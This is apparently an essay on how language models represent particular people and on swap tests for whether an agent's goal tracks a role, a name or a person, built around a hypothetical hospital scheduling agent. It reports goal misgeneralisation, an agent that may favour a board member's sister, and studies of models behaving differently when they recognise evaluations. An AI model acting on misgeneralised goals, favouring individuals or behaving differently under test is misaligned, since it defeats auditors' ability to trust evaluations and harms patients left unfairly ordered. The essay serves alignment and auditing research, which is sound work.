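Sakata and colleagues tested ambiguous names and varied names separately. A name is ambiguous if it refers to different things in different texts. "Oxford", for example, can refer to a city or a university. They measured ambiguity by H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of the name's uses that refer to thing i. H is zero if the name always refers to the same thing, and highest if its uses are evenly divided. To measure how varied the names for one thing are, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another and divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "Obama" into the twelve-character "Barack Obama" takes seven changes, so the difference is 7/12, or about 0.58.

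The five models were GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, all much smaller than today's leading systems. They processed about 160,000 English sentences. Because these models can use only the text before a word, Sakata and colleagues presented each sentence twice in a row and took the model's internal state at the name's second appearance, by which point the model had processed the whole sentence once. The scores below summarise F1 across levels of difficulty.

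| | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, best layer of each | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.66 to 0.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The first column groups the data by name and the second by the thing named, so the two are not directly comparable. The rise between layers is more informative. At layer 0, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together. By layer 8, the network has combined each mention with the words around it, and the two Georgias form separate clusters.

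For varied names, the scores fall again in layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may interfere with keeping entities apart. So even within one sentence, how stable a representation looks depends on the layer. Llama-2 7B also scored only 0.5 when the names for one entity were very different, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also gone by "Taugrés".

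These scores show what someone can extract from the network, which may be more than the network itself uses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random points score almost perfectly, so Sakata and colleagues first compressed each state to 20 numbers, using the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the things named. This compression alone can't have produced the high scores, because an older kind of word representation that ignores context scored much lower after the same compression. But we need other evidence that the separation affects what a model writes.

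Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in", using different names for the same organisation. The most common answer made up 71% of answers on average for 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar, and 39% for 20 whose alternative names were very different. This fits the idea that scattered representations lead to inconsistent answers, although the model may not have known some of the unusual names.

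The other, more direct test inserted the internal state for a mention of, say, San Diego at the X in "Does X refer to San Diego or San Francisco?" Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The state therefore carries information about identity that the model can use. However, how well a thing's cluster was separated from others only weakly predicted whether the model chose correctly (a correlation of 0.18).

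Most of this evidence is about things in general, and people may be harder to tell apart. In an older study, *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, Bruera and Herbelot (2021) split 59 novels in half, built a representation of each character from each half, and tried to match the two. Every model they tried, including BERT, did worse with characters than with common nouns from the same novels. The results also correlated strongly with the number of characters in a novel, which they attribute to competition between similar representations. Like characters in a novel, patients on a ward share a setting and take part in the same events, so a network may also have trouble telling them apart.

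### Neurons for famous names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for a single neuron that is active for one person, which would be much more specific than a cluster. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has such "grandmother cells", so called because one of them might respond only to your grandmother.

In this study, a neuron is a small unit that detects a pattern in a token's state and adds something to that state in response. Yona and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. They expressed this activity as a number z, which is how far it lies from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts, in standard deviations. Each neuron then received a stability score:

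S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean z of 10 across the prompts about Trump scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 20 if its standard deviation is 5. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate for Trump.

Every name has a highest-scoring neuron, so Yona and colleagues ran two further tests on 200 popular people, places and other subjects. Most of their results are for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, where 99% of the candidate neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

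The suppression test multiplies a candidate neuron's activity by a negative number. Doing this to the candidate for Barack Obama reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed the test, meaning that suppressing them damaged recall of the matching subject without disrupting the model generally.

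In the injection test, the model receives a question without the person's name, such as "Who is the spouse of X?", with the state at X set to an average over many subjects. The researchers then activate one person's neuron, such as Obama's, at that position. For 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% either without the neuron or with another person's neuron. A single neuron therefore often had nearly the same effect as the name, although 63.3% may be somewhat optimistic because Yona and colleagues chose the best activation strength for each subject.

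The neuron also stays the same under many changes of spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. After further training to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 subjects kept the same top neuron.

For Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, this is good evidence that the representation survives changes of name and affects what the model writes. It does not extend to famous people generally. Only 26 of the 48 people on the list passed the suppression test, and those who failed include George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali. The results are also much weaker in models from other developers:

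| Model | Neurons passing suppression, out of 200 | Of these, subjects passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four other models, a changed spelling or script led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, gave weaker results than Qwen2.5-7B did. These models may still represent a person in a stable way across many neurons, which this method would miss.

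The neurons that passed the suppression test include ones for "David", "Paul", "Peter" and "Jacob". A prompt such as "The origin of David" doesn't specify which David is meant, so the neuron might be for the biblical king or for whatever the model has learned to associate with the name. Krishna and the Norse god Thor also have neurons that passed. King Arthur, who probably never existed, has a candidate neuron, although it failed the test. The procedure can therefore find a neuron for any name that people have written enough about, so finding one doesn't show that the name belongs to only one person or that the person is real.

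Some neurons don't even distinguish between subjects on the list. "Helen of Troy" and "Troy" share one, as do "Atlético de Madrid" and "Madrid". But "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" have different neurons, although most readers would say that both concern the same man. This is probably because the researchers measured activity at the last token of each name. The last word of "Helen of Troy" is "Troy", so a neuron that responds to the city would also score well for her. An auditor who found a neuron for "Ana Ruiz" would have to rule out that it responded only to "Ruiz".

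### People the model meets in the prompt

The scheduling agent probably has no neuron for Ana Ruiz, because she is unlikely to appear in its training data. Any representation the agent has of her must come from her record.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied how much of a name a network stores at the name's last token. They copied the state at that token, gave it back to the model with a learned instruction to write out the name, and checked whether the output matched the name exactly. With only the state and the instruction, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names. Phi-2's success rate rose from 64% to 93% when it was also given the original text.

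Names seem to have a special status in these models. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random sequences of three tokens, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them from the state alone, and at most 19% with the text available. But success with names depended mainly on how often the name occurred in a large collection of training text, and less on how many tokens it had. We therefore expect the state for an unusual name to contain less of the name, so the model has to look back at the prompt for the rest. The model's representation of a private person may consist partly of the ability to find the right place in the text.

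If a prompt describes several people, such as Ruiz in bed 9 and Okafor in bed 4, the network has to keep track of who is in which bed as well as find the right place. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using prompts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives.

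They proposed that the network adds a label to each name and the same label to whatever goes with it. In simplified notation, the state at the k-th name is

f(name) + b(k)

Here f(name) represents the name, and b(k) is a *binding ID*, which marks the name as belonging to the k-th pair. The state for the k-th country contains a matching ID. When someone asks about Bob, the model looks up the country whose ID matches his.

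If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the facts. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the labels for the first and second pairs, and used it to swap the labels without changing the names or countries in the prompt. The table gives Llama 30B's accuracy, measured against the facts in the prompt.

| Labels exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
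|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the labels on the countries made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on both the people and the countries restored the correct pairs. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt describe the altered model as "believing" the new arrangement, but say this is only shorthand.

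They found binding IDs in all sufficiently large models of the Llama and Pythia families, though one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. The results show that a network can distinguish people who appear only in its prompt, and that this distinction affects its answers. But these IDs don't identify the person. Whoever comes first gets the first ID, whether that is Alice in one prompt or Ruiz in another. The ID is part of the network's activity while it processes the prompt, and training does not store it.

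In these prompts, every person had exactly one name and no two people shared one. Neither is always true in the hospital's records. If the agent reads the records of Ana Ruiz and Unknown Female 3 in one prompt, it would presumably give them different labels, because nothing in the text shows that they are the same woman. Two patients called Ana Ruiz might also get different labels, but a question about "Ana Ruiz" would then match both, and the agent would need something besides the name, such as a date of birth, to find the right one.

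### Namesakes from the Mongol world

Historians also have to distinguish people who share a name. Sources on the Mongol Empire mention two women named Oghul Qaimish, whom historians can tell apart only by their dates, relatives and political circumstances. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, built a test from cases like this. They gave models two names from historical sources and asked whether both referred to the same person, with "same", "different" and "ambiguous" as the possible answers. Sometimes each name came with a short description of the person's family, office or role in events, drawn from that name's source.

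Chen and Zhang required a source for every description and independent evidence for the two sides of a same-person pair. They discarded a preliminary version in which two names for the same person sometimes came with the same description, which gave the answer away. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the 108 test questions that had suitable evidence. In half of the pairs, both sides referred to the same person.

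| Model | Names only | Names and descriptions | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 99 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 | 100 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 | 88 | 94 |

The larger models scored very low in the first column because they mostly answered "ambiguous", which counted as wrong, not because they confused people. When they had only names and gave a definite answer, they were nearly always right. Qwen3-8B never answered "ambiguous", which explains its higher score.

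Five of the 108 pairs were different people with exactly the same name. With names only, the five models got 0 out of 25 correct. With descriptions, they got 24 correct and answered "ambiguous" once. This large change rests on only five pairs, and "ambiguous" is arguably the best answer about two identical names with no other information. However, Qwen3-8B never gave that answer, so it must have treated the two people as one in all five pairs.

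The models could therefore distinguish obscure namesakes when the prompt contained the relevant facts. All five also matched all 54 pairs of names that belonged to the same person. The descriptions alone were usually enough, so the models didn't need to have learned about these people in training. When Chen and Zhang gave the models descriptions of other people and told them about the mismatch, scores fell sharply, so the models had not been relying merely on the presence of historical prose. But this doesn't show whether they would detect a mismatch nobody mentioned, such as Okafor's blood results in Ruiz's record.

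Qwen3-8B made 13 mistakes when it had both names and descriptions, and each time it merged two people into one. None of the 13 pairs had identical names. In ten of these cases, it had answered correctly when the names were hidden. In four, its explanation mentioned conflicts between the two people's lives, but it still answered "same". Its overall scores with and without the names don't differ significantly, so this might not be a general weakness. In a hospital, this kind of mistake would mean treating two patients with different names and dates of birth as one person.

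The test also made identity the explicit question. A model that can tell two people apart when asked may not do so during another task, such as sorting patients. Chen and Zhang examined only the models' answers, so we don't know whether GPT-5.6 or Gemini had distinct internal representations of the two women called Oghul Qaimish.

### One person's names in two scripts

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models identify two different names as belonging to the same person, and compares the results with the network's internal representations. It uses 601 pairs, each consisting of a person's usual name and another name, such as a birth name or pseudonym. Each name appears in the Latin alphabet or in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. For comparison, the paper also pairs each person's name with that of someone similar, such as Lady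 Gaga's with Reese Witherspoon's.

The prompts gave the models no biographical evidence. When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs if both names were in Latin script, but only 8.5% if both were in Devanagari. It correctly rejected over 98% of the different-person pairs in either script. When the question was in English, it recognised 56.3% of the same-person pairs in Latin script and 28.2% in Devanagari.

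This model tends strongly to answer "no", while Gemma-2-2b tends to answer "yes". With both names in Devanagari and the question in Marathi, Gemma answered "yes" for 91.8% of the same-person pairs, but also for about three quarters of the different-person pairs. A high score on one kind of pair is therefore weak evidence that either model can tell people apart.

Gopal and colleagues looked at the score that Qwen2.5-7B gave to "yes" minus the score it gave to "no". This difference was usually too low for a "yes", but it tended to be higher for pairs of names that belonged to the same person. On a further set of names in Malayalam, the model identified only 5.3% of the same-person pairs. But a randomly chosen same-person pair had a higher difference than a randomly chosen different-person pair 92.5% of the time.

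Much of the error came from the model's threshold for answering "yes" rather than "no". For Devanagari names with questions in Marathi, adding a constant to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores raised the model's average accuracy across the two kinds of pair from 52.5% to 87.9%. The script still mattered, because the scores separated the two kinds of pair slightly less well in Devanagari than in Latin.

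Probes found the same hidden information. A probe trained on the network's states for Latin names told the two kinds of Devanagari pair apart with 92.5% accuracy, but a simple program that only compared spellings reached 93.3%. When Gopal and colleagues chose different-person pairs with more similar names, the probe still reached 90.8%, while the spelling program fell to 79.6%. The network's states therefore contain more information than these simple spelling comparisons capture, but Gopal and colleagues caution that the extra information could come from subtler spelling patterns or from how familiar the names are.

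To see which states affect the answer, the researchers replaced the state at one of the names with the corresponding state from a prompt with at least one Latin name. Replacing it at the second name, in the middle layers, pushed the model towards "yes", while replacing it at the first name had little effect. The second name is the earliest point where the network has read both names and can compare them. A general adjustment at that point, learned from one set of people's names, raised recognition of a separate set of people from 6.5% to 33.5%. Most of this improvement came from shifting the model's threshold between "yes" and "no".

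The top neuron for "Paris" in Qwen2.5-7B was the same across several scripts, but a closely related version of that model often failed to recognise one person under two names. The tasks differ, since Paris is far better known than most of the people on Gopal and colleagues' list, and a birth name can look nothing like a pseudonym. Still, a network can contain the information that two names refer to the same person and give output that contradicts it.

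### Obama and Ruiz

The evidence looks quite different for someone famous, such as Obama, and for someone known only from a prompt, such as Ruiz.

| Requirement | Famous people | People known only from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different names | Partly met: the same neuron for most spellings of "Barack Obama" in Qwen2.5-7B, but weaker results in other families and many errors across scripts | Met in the answers of five models when descriptions were available; untested inside the network |
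| Different people, same name | Largely met by layer 8 in Llama-2 7B when the context shows which is meant | Met in the answers of five models when descriptions were available (24 of 25 correct), but on only five pairs; untested inside the network |
| Effect on what the model writes | Clearly met for many famous names in Qwen2.5-7B, less often in OLMo-7B, rarely in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Met through binding IDs in large Llama and Pythia models |

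The right-hand column counts the obscure figures in Chen and Zhang's test as known only from the prompt, although some of them probably appeared in training data. Each column also combines results from different models, so neither shows one representation that meets all three requirements. The neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B comes closest, but there is no test of whether it stays inactive when "Obama" means Michelle.

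When Ruiz's record is in the conversation, the agent could connect her name with her bed and her score, and a capable model could distinguish her from another Ana Ruiz if their records differed. It could also work out that Unknown Female 3 is Ruiz if both records contained enough about her. But the record for Unknown Female 3 is mostly blank, and without that evidence the agent would have two representations of one woman.

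## Testing whether a goal follows a role, a name or a person

An agent that can tell Ana Ruiz from every other patient might still have no goal about her. It might want whoever is at highest risk to go first, and use what it knows about Ruiz only to work out that she is that patient today. Such a goal is *role-directed*, meaning it is about whoever fits a description at the time. A *person-directed* goal is about one particular person, even after that person stops fitting the description. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the same person fits, so an auditor has to see what the agent does when somebody else fits instead.

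### Why training can leave the goal open

Suppose the developers trained the scheduling agent on one ward for a year, and rewarded it whenever the head of the ward approved its schedule. Dr Haddad was the head all year. An agent that learned to seek the approval of whoever heads the ward would have received the same reward as an agent that learned to seek Haddad's approval. If Dr Weiss then takes over, the role-directed agent will try to satisfy Weiss, while the person-directed agent will keep doing what Haddad liked.

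The reward in this example was correct every time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such feedback as underspecified, because several goals are consistent with it. Training adjusts a network's internal settings until the network scores well on the training data. Two sets of settings may both score well on that data but produce different behaviour in a new situation. Which set training arrives at depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random values the network started with.

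In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system in a new situation keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view it as achieving that goal well. They don't require the system to represent or desire the goal, so an interpretationist can accept their results as evidence about goals more readily than a representationalist can.

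The researchers' main example is an agent in a simulated world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner, a simple program that always took the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then substituted an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe its losses and so had the information it needed to stop. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck and did nothing coherent. They count this as a loss of ability, not a change of goal.

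*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced this agent, reports that the agent even repeated the wrong path after the partner had left. The paper also mentions a possible follow-up in which the spheres are moved when the partner leaves but keep their order. The agent would presumably go to the new positions if it had learned the order, and to the old ones if it had learned the route.

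Throughout training, the partner was both "the one accompanying me" and "the one who knows the order". Only the first description fits the anti-expert, so when the agent followed the anti-expert, its behaviour matched that description. This result distinguishes between the two roles, but it does not show whether the agent had any attachment to its original partner, because it never had to choose between that partner and another.

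Language models can show the same problem without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it worked out expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, by asking the user for the unknown values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it often asked, "What's 6?" The samples fit both asking for unknown values and always asking something before answering.

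The same paper describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Its goal could be to arrange whatever Alice prefers or to book restaurants. Once she prefers video calls, an assistant with the restaurant goal keeps booking tables and may try to persuade her to go. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training and a system's goal may depend on any of them. In the hospital, Haddad's position was one such feature. But the researchers designed many of their examples to produce the problem, so we can't infer how common it is.

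### Newer results

Brown and Young (2026) studied the problem more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach a goal object in a maze. Twelve agents were trained on one object, and the rest were trained on one object and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross might have learned to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses. To find out which, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for every possible pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

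Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. When the two goal objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent trained under Haddad and later retrained under Weiss might therefore keep some of its earlier goal, and an auditor who knew only about the latest training could miss this.

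These were small networks that learned from images, so we can't infer from the results which features a language model would favour. The results also apply only to goals about kinds of object, because every episode had a new maze with a new cross, and an agent couldn't learn to pursue one particular cross.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, because their short training episodes had nearly always contained monsters. Agents trained on longer episodes, some of which continued after the monsters were gone, didn't make this mistake.

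*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the weight training gives to rare situations also matters. Suppose Haddad was away one day in every hundred, and a deputy served as head of the ward that day. An agent that cared only about Haddad's approval could still earn 99% of the possible reward, so training that maximises average reward but stops slightly short of the best result might leave that goal in place. *Regret* is the difference between the most reward an agent could have got in a situation and the reward it actually got. On the deputy's day, the agent's regret could be as high as the whole day's reward, so training that minimises the largest expected regret would penalise the goal heavily.

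The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the ideal behaviour. Neither approach would help if nobody ever stood in for Haddad during training, because the two goals would then earn the same reward every day.

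### Goals that developers state through a role

Developers often want a goal to follow a role. In the document describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic distinguishes operators, who build products with Claude, from users, who talk to it. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user is "determined by their role in the conversation". One developer can be both, and another copy of Claude can fill either role.

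The document treats Anthropic differently, since it mentions the company by name. It also says that Claude should trust Anthropic more than operators and users because Anthropic trains Claude and has primary responsibility for it. If another company took over that responsibility, the reason would apply to the new company but the name would not. Claude's ordinary training would not distinguish trust in Anthropic by name from trust in whichever company is responsible for Claude, just as the year on the ward did not distinguish Haddad from the head of the ward, although Anthropic could write training examples that do. The document warns that people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate Claude, so the name alone is not supposed to be enough to earn that trust.

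Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a system A as aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He means this de dicto, so the description "what H wants it to do" is part of A's goal. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H actually prefers oranges. A is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

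This suggests a simple test, which is to tell A that H prefers oranges. An aligned system should switch to oranges, while a system that simply wanted to buy apples would have no reason to switch. One objection to the definition is that it doesn't specify how badly A can misjudge H's wishes and still count as trying to fulfil them. The definition also leaves open whether H is a person or a position. An agent that tries to do what Haddad wants and an agent that tries to do what the head of the ward wants could both satisfy it while Haddad runs the ward, but they would be trying to serve different people once Haddad leaves.

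Phil Goetz argues that any system that copies human values has to settle questions of this kind. People care a great deal about other people, and Goetz describes three ways for an AI system to copy this:

- It could care about human beings, as that particular group.
- It could care about whoever has the qualities that people give as their reason for caring about humans.
- It could care about "us", the group to which the one who cares belongs.

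Philosophers call an attitude *de se* ("about oneself") if whoever holds it is thinking of themselves as "I" or "we", as in the third case. If human concern for humans is de se, an AI system that copied it faithfully would care about AI systems. Goetz thinks this is the most likely explanation of human values, so he sees a serious risk in copying them.

Suppose a hospital's agent learns from the nurses on Ward 4, who favour Ward 4's patients. If the hospital then moves the agent to Ward 6, it might favour the patients who were on Ward 4 when it left, whoever is on Ward 4 now, or the patients on its own new ward.

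Goetz's argument applies to a system that adopts people's values as its own. But a system that watches someone reach for a biscuit would normally conclude that this person wants the biscuit, without coming to want one itself. Goetz replies that helping someone sensibly requires knowing why they want something, which brings back the three readings. That seems right about what the system needs to understand, but it is a weaker claim than saying the system will end up caring about the wrong group.

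John Wentworth raises a different difficulty, which is that human values are about things in people's models of the world. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy, but we can only infer happiness, as we infer most of what we care about. An AI system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person has in mind. Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to it either, as with Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

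When the hospital says that the patient at highest risk should go first, it means the patient in most danger. The agent's goal might instead be about the risk score it sees in the record. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, the patient with the highest score may not be the one in most danger. An auditor could test which of the two the goal is about by leaving Ruiz's score at 0.81 and adding a doctor's note that the score came from somebody else's blood.

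Wentworth also points out that we can't tell from people's choices how much they value the happiness of someone those choices will never affect. Any behavioural test has this limit. Once Ruiz has gone home and the agent can do nothing more for her, we can't tell from its schedules whether it still wants her to be well.

### Three swaps on the ward

A swap test varies the description, the name and the person separately to see which one the agent's behaviour follows. Suppose the lawyer suspects that the scheduling agent favours Ruiz, whose brother sits on the hospital board. The agent may have a role-directed goal about the patient at highest risk, a person-directed goal about Ruiz, or just a response to the words "Ana Ruiz", like the model that gave wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

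The agent reads the records at eight and puts Ruiz first. At noon, in the same conversation, the auditor changes what it reads. The timing matters because an agent that starts afresh may have had no earlier contact with Ruiz from which a goal about her could have come. The auditor makes one of these changes in each run:

1. Ruiz's score falls from 0.81 to 0.52. Okafor's stays at 0.64, so he is now the patient at highest risk.
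2. Ruiz's score falls to 0.52, and her record now bears the name Clara Mendes, with the same record number as before.
3. Ruiz's score falls to 0.52 under her own name, and a second Ana Ruiz arrives with a different record number and a score of 0.30.

| | Swap 1: lower score | Swap 2: new name | Swap 3: namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-directed goal | Okafor first | Okafor first | Okafor first |
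| Person-directed goal | Ruiz first | "Clara Mendes" first | The original Ruiz first |
| Response to the name | Ruiz first | Probably Okafor first | Either Ana Ruiz first |

Ruiz's score has to stay low in Swaps 2 and 3. If it were still 0.81, she would go first under both a role-directed and a person-directed goal, so the result would not distinguish them. In Swap 2, an agent that responds only to the name no longer has that name to respond to, so it presumably uses the scores. In Swap 3, that agent has no reason to prefer one Ana Ruiz to the other. It may still choose the original by chance, so the auditor has to repeat this swap several times.

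If an agent puts Ruiz first in Swaps 1 and 3 but not in Swap 2, its goal may still be about Ruiz, and it might not have realised who Clara Mendes was. Lois Lane similarly doesn't show Clark Kent her feelings for Superman, because she doesn't know they are the same person. The auditor can ask the agent afterwards which patient had that record number in the morning, but the agent may know the answer without having used it when making the schedule.

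An agent that always favoured Okafor would look role-directed in all three swaps, so as a control the auditor should repeat the swaps with other patients in his place. The auditor should also vary the order of the records, in case the agent tends to choose whoever comes first in the prompt.

Even with these controls, a role-directed result shows only that the agent follows some description that fits the new patient. As in Fodor's third reading, "the patient at highest risk" may be the auditor's description rather than the agent's.

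### Seven runs out of ten

Suppose the auditor runs Swap 1 ten times, and the agent puts Okafor first seven times and Ruiz first three times. An agent can make mistakes whatever its goal is, so the auditor has to estimate how often an agent with each kind of goal would follow the description. In this invented example, the probability is 0.9 for a role-directed goal and 0.1 for a person-directed goal.

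If the runs are independent and p is the probability of following the description, the probability of seven such runs and three others, in a given order, is p⁷(1 − p)³. The likelihood ratio compares this probability under the two hypotheses:

(0.9⁷ × 0.1³) / (0.1⁷ × 0.9³) = 9⁴ = 6,561

Each run that follows the description multiplies the ratio by 9, and each run that stays with Ruiz divides it by 9. Seven runs followed the description and three stayed with Ruiz, which leaves four factors of 9. The results are therefore 6,561 times as probable if the goal is role-directed as they are if it is person-directed.

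The comparison considered only two possibilities, so it doesn't establish that the agent has a role-directed goal. An agent might also have a mixed tendency and follow the description 70% of the time. The table includes this third hypothesis and gives the probability that the agent follows the description in exactly seven runs, in any order.

| Hypothesis | Probability of following the description | Probability of exactly 7 out of 10 |
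|---|---|---|
| Role-directed goal | 0.9 | 5.7% |
| Person-directed goal | 0.1 | 0.0009% |
| Mixed tendency | 0.7 | 26.7% |

The mixed tendency fits about 4.6 times better than the role-directed goal. That ratio overstates the evidence for the mixed tendency, because the auditor chose 0.7 after seeing the results. If the auditor had instead treated every tendency between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, the probability of exactly seven would be 1/11, or 9.1%, only about 1.6 times the figure for the role-directed goal. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the two explanations. If the agent followed the description in 70 runs out of 100, a tendency of 0.7 would fit millions of times better than the role-directed goal, and choosing 0.7 after seeing the results would hardly matter.

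A mixed tendency can have several causes. Brown and Young summarised their agents' preferences fairly well by giving each object a score. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. When they fitted the scores to some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the other pairs. On this model, a tendency of 0.7 means that treating the patient at highest risk scores 0.85 higher than treating Ruiz, so the agent would be giving some weight to both. But the agent could also produce this frequency by always treating the patient at highest risk except when Ruiz's record came first in the prompt, so the auditor should check what the three exceptions had in common.

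The lawyer would care most about the three runs in which Ruiz kept her place although Okafor was at higher risk. The agent may have had a reason unrelated to who Ruiz is. To check, the auditor can run the same swap with other patients in her position, each starting at 0.81 and falling to 0.52. If they also keep their places about three times in ten, the agent is probably just reluctant to change a schedule. If only Ruiz does, the suspicion of favouritism is much stronger.

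### How a swap test can mislead

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new situations, and the observer must be able to see everything relevant and design the situations. The hospital's auditor can design the situations but can't rely on the other assumptions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that different attributions of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

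The agent may infer that the swap is a test. It might be suspicious that a score fell from 0.81 to 0.52 in four hours, or that a second Ana Ruiz arrived on the same day. An agent that favoured Ruiz but recognised the test could put Okafor first, as a role-directed agent would.

Evidence is mixed on how much recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour. Among the studies that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being evaluated. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly. In another study, further training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer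 even though they never mentioned being evaluated. The auditor therefore can't assume that the agent believed the swap was real just because its written reasoning doesn't mention a test.

The auditor also can't rely on asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers gave four models criminal instructions and added a sentence telling them to say whether they were in an evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was in an evaluation every time, and GPT 5.2 did in seven runs out of ten, but the transcripts showed models treating the added sentence as a sign of an evaluation. It is safer to make the test resemble ordinary use, with real record formats and plausible reasons for each change.

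Swap 2 treats the record number as a sign that Clara Mendes is the same woman, but "the patient with record number 4471" is also a description, which fits whoever has that number. An agent that follows the number from one name to another may therefore have a goal about whoever holds it, rather than about Ruiz. The auditor could test this by moving the number to Okafor's record, but the agent would then have to recognise Ruiz by something else, such as her date of birth, and the same doubt would apply to that.

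A correction is more informative. Suppose a clerk writes, "We put 4471 on the wrong record this morning. The woman you scheduled first is under 2098." An agent with a goal about the number should stay with 4471, whereas an agent that uses the number only to keep track of a woman should move to 2098. The test still consists only of text. The essay *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* criticises an experiment in which a user types that he needs to shut an AI system down. Typing this doesn't shut the system down, and someone who really wanted to shut it down might stop the program on the server. Similarly, typing "0.52" next to Ruiz's name doesn't make her safer. If the agent realises that the record is invented, its response may reveal little about what it would do for the real Ruiz.

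The result is also hard to interpret if the goal is *instrumental*, meaning the agent has it only as a means to something else. An agent that wanted Ruiz treated first only because of her score could drop that goal at noon. Swap 1 would then reveal the agent's role-directed goal but not the goal it had about Ruiz in the morning.

The auditor could also wrongly conclude that the agent's goal is about a particular person. The agent might keep Ruiz first at noon because she has already fasted for her operation and the theatre is ready. Its goal could still be to treat patients in order of risk with as little disruption as possible. The auditor can check this by repeating the swap when changing the schedule would cause no disruption.

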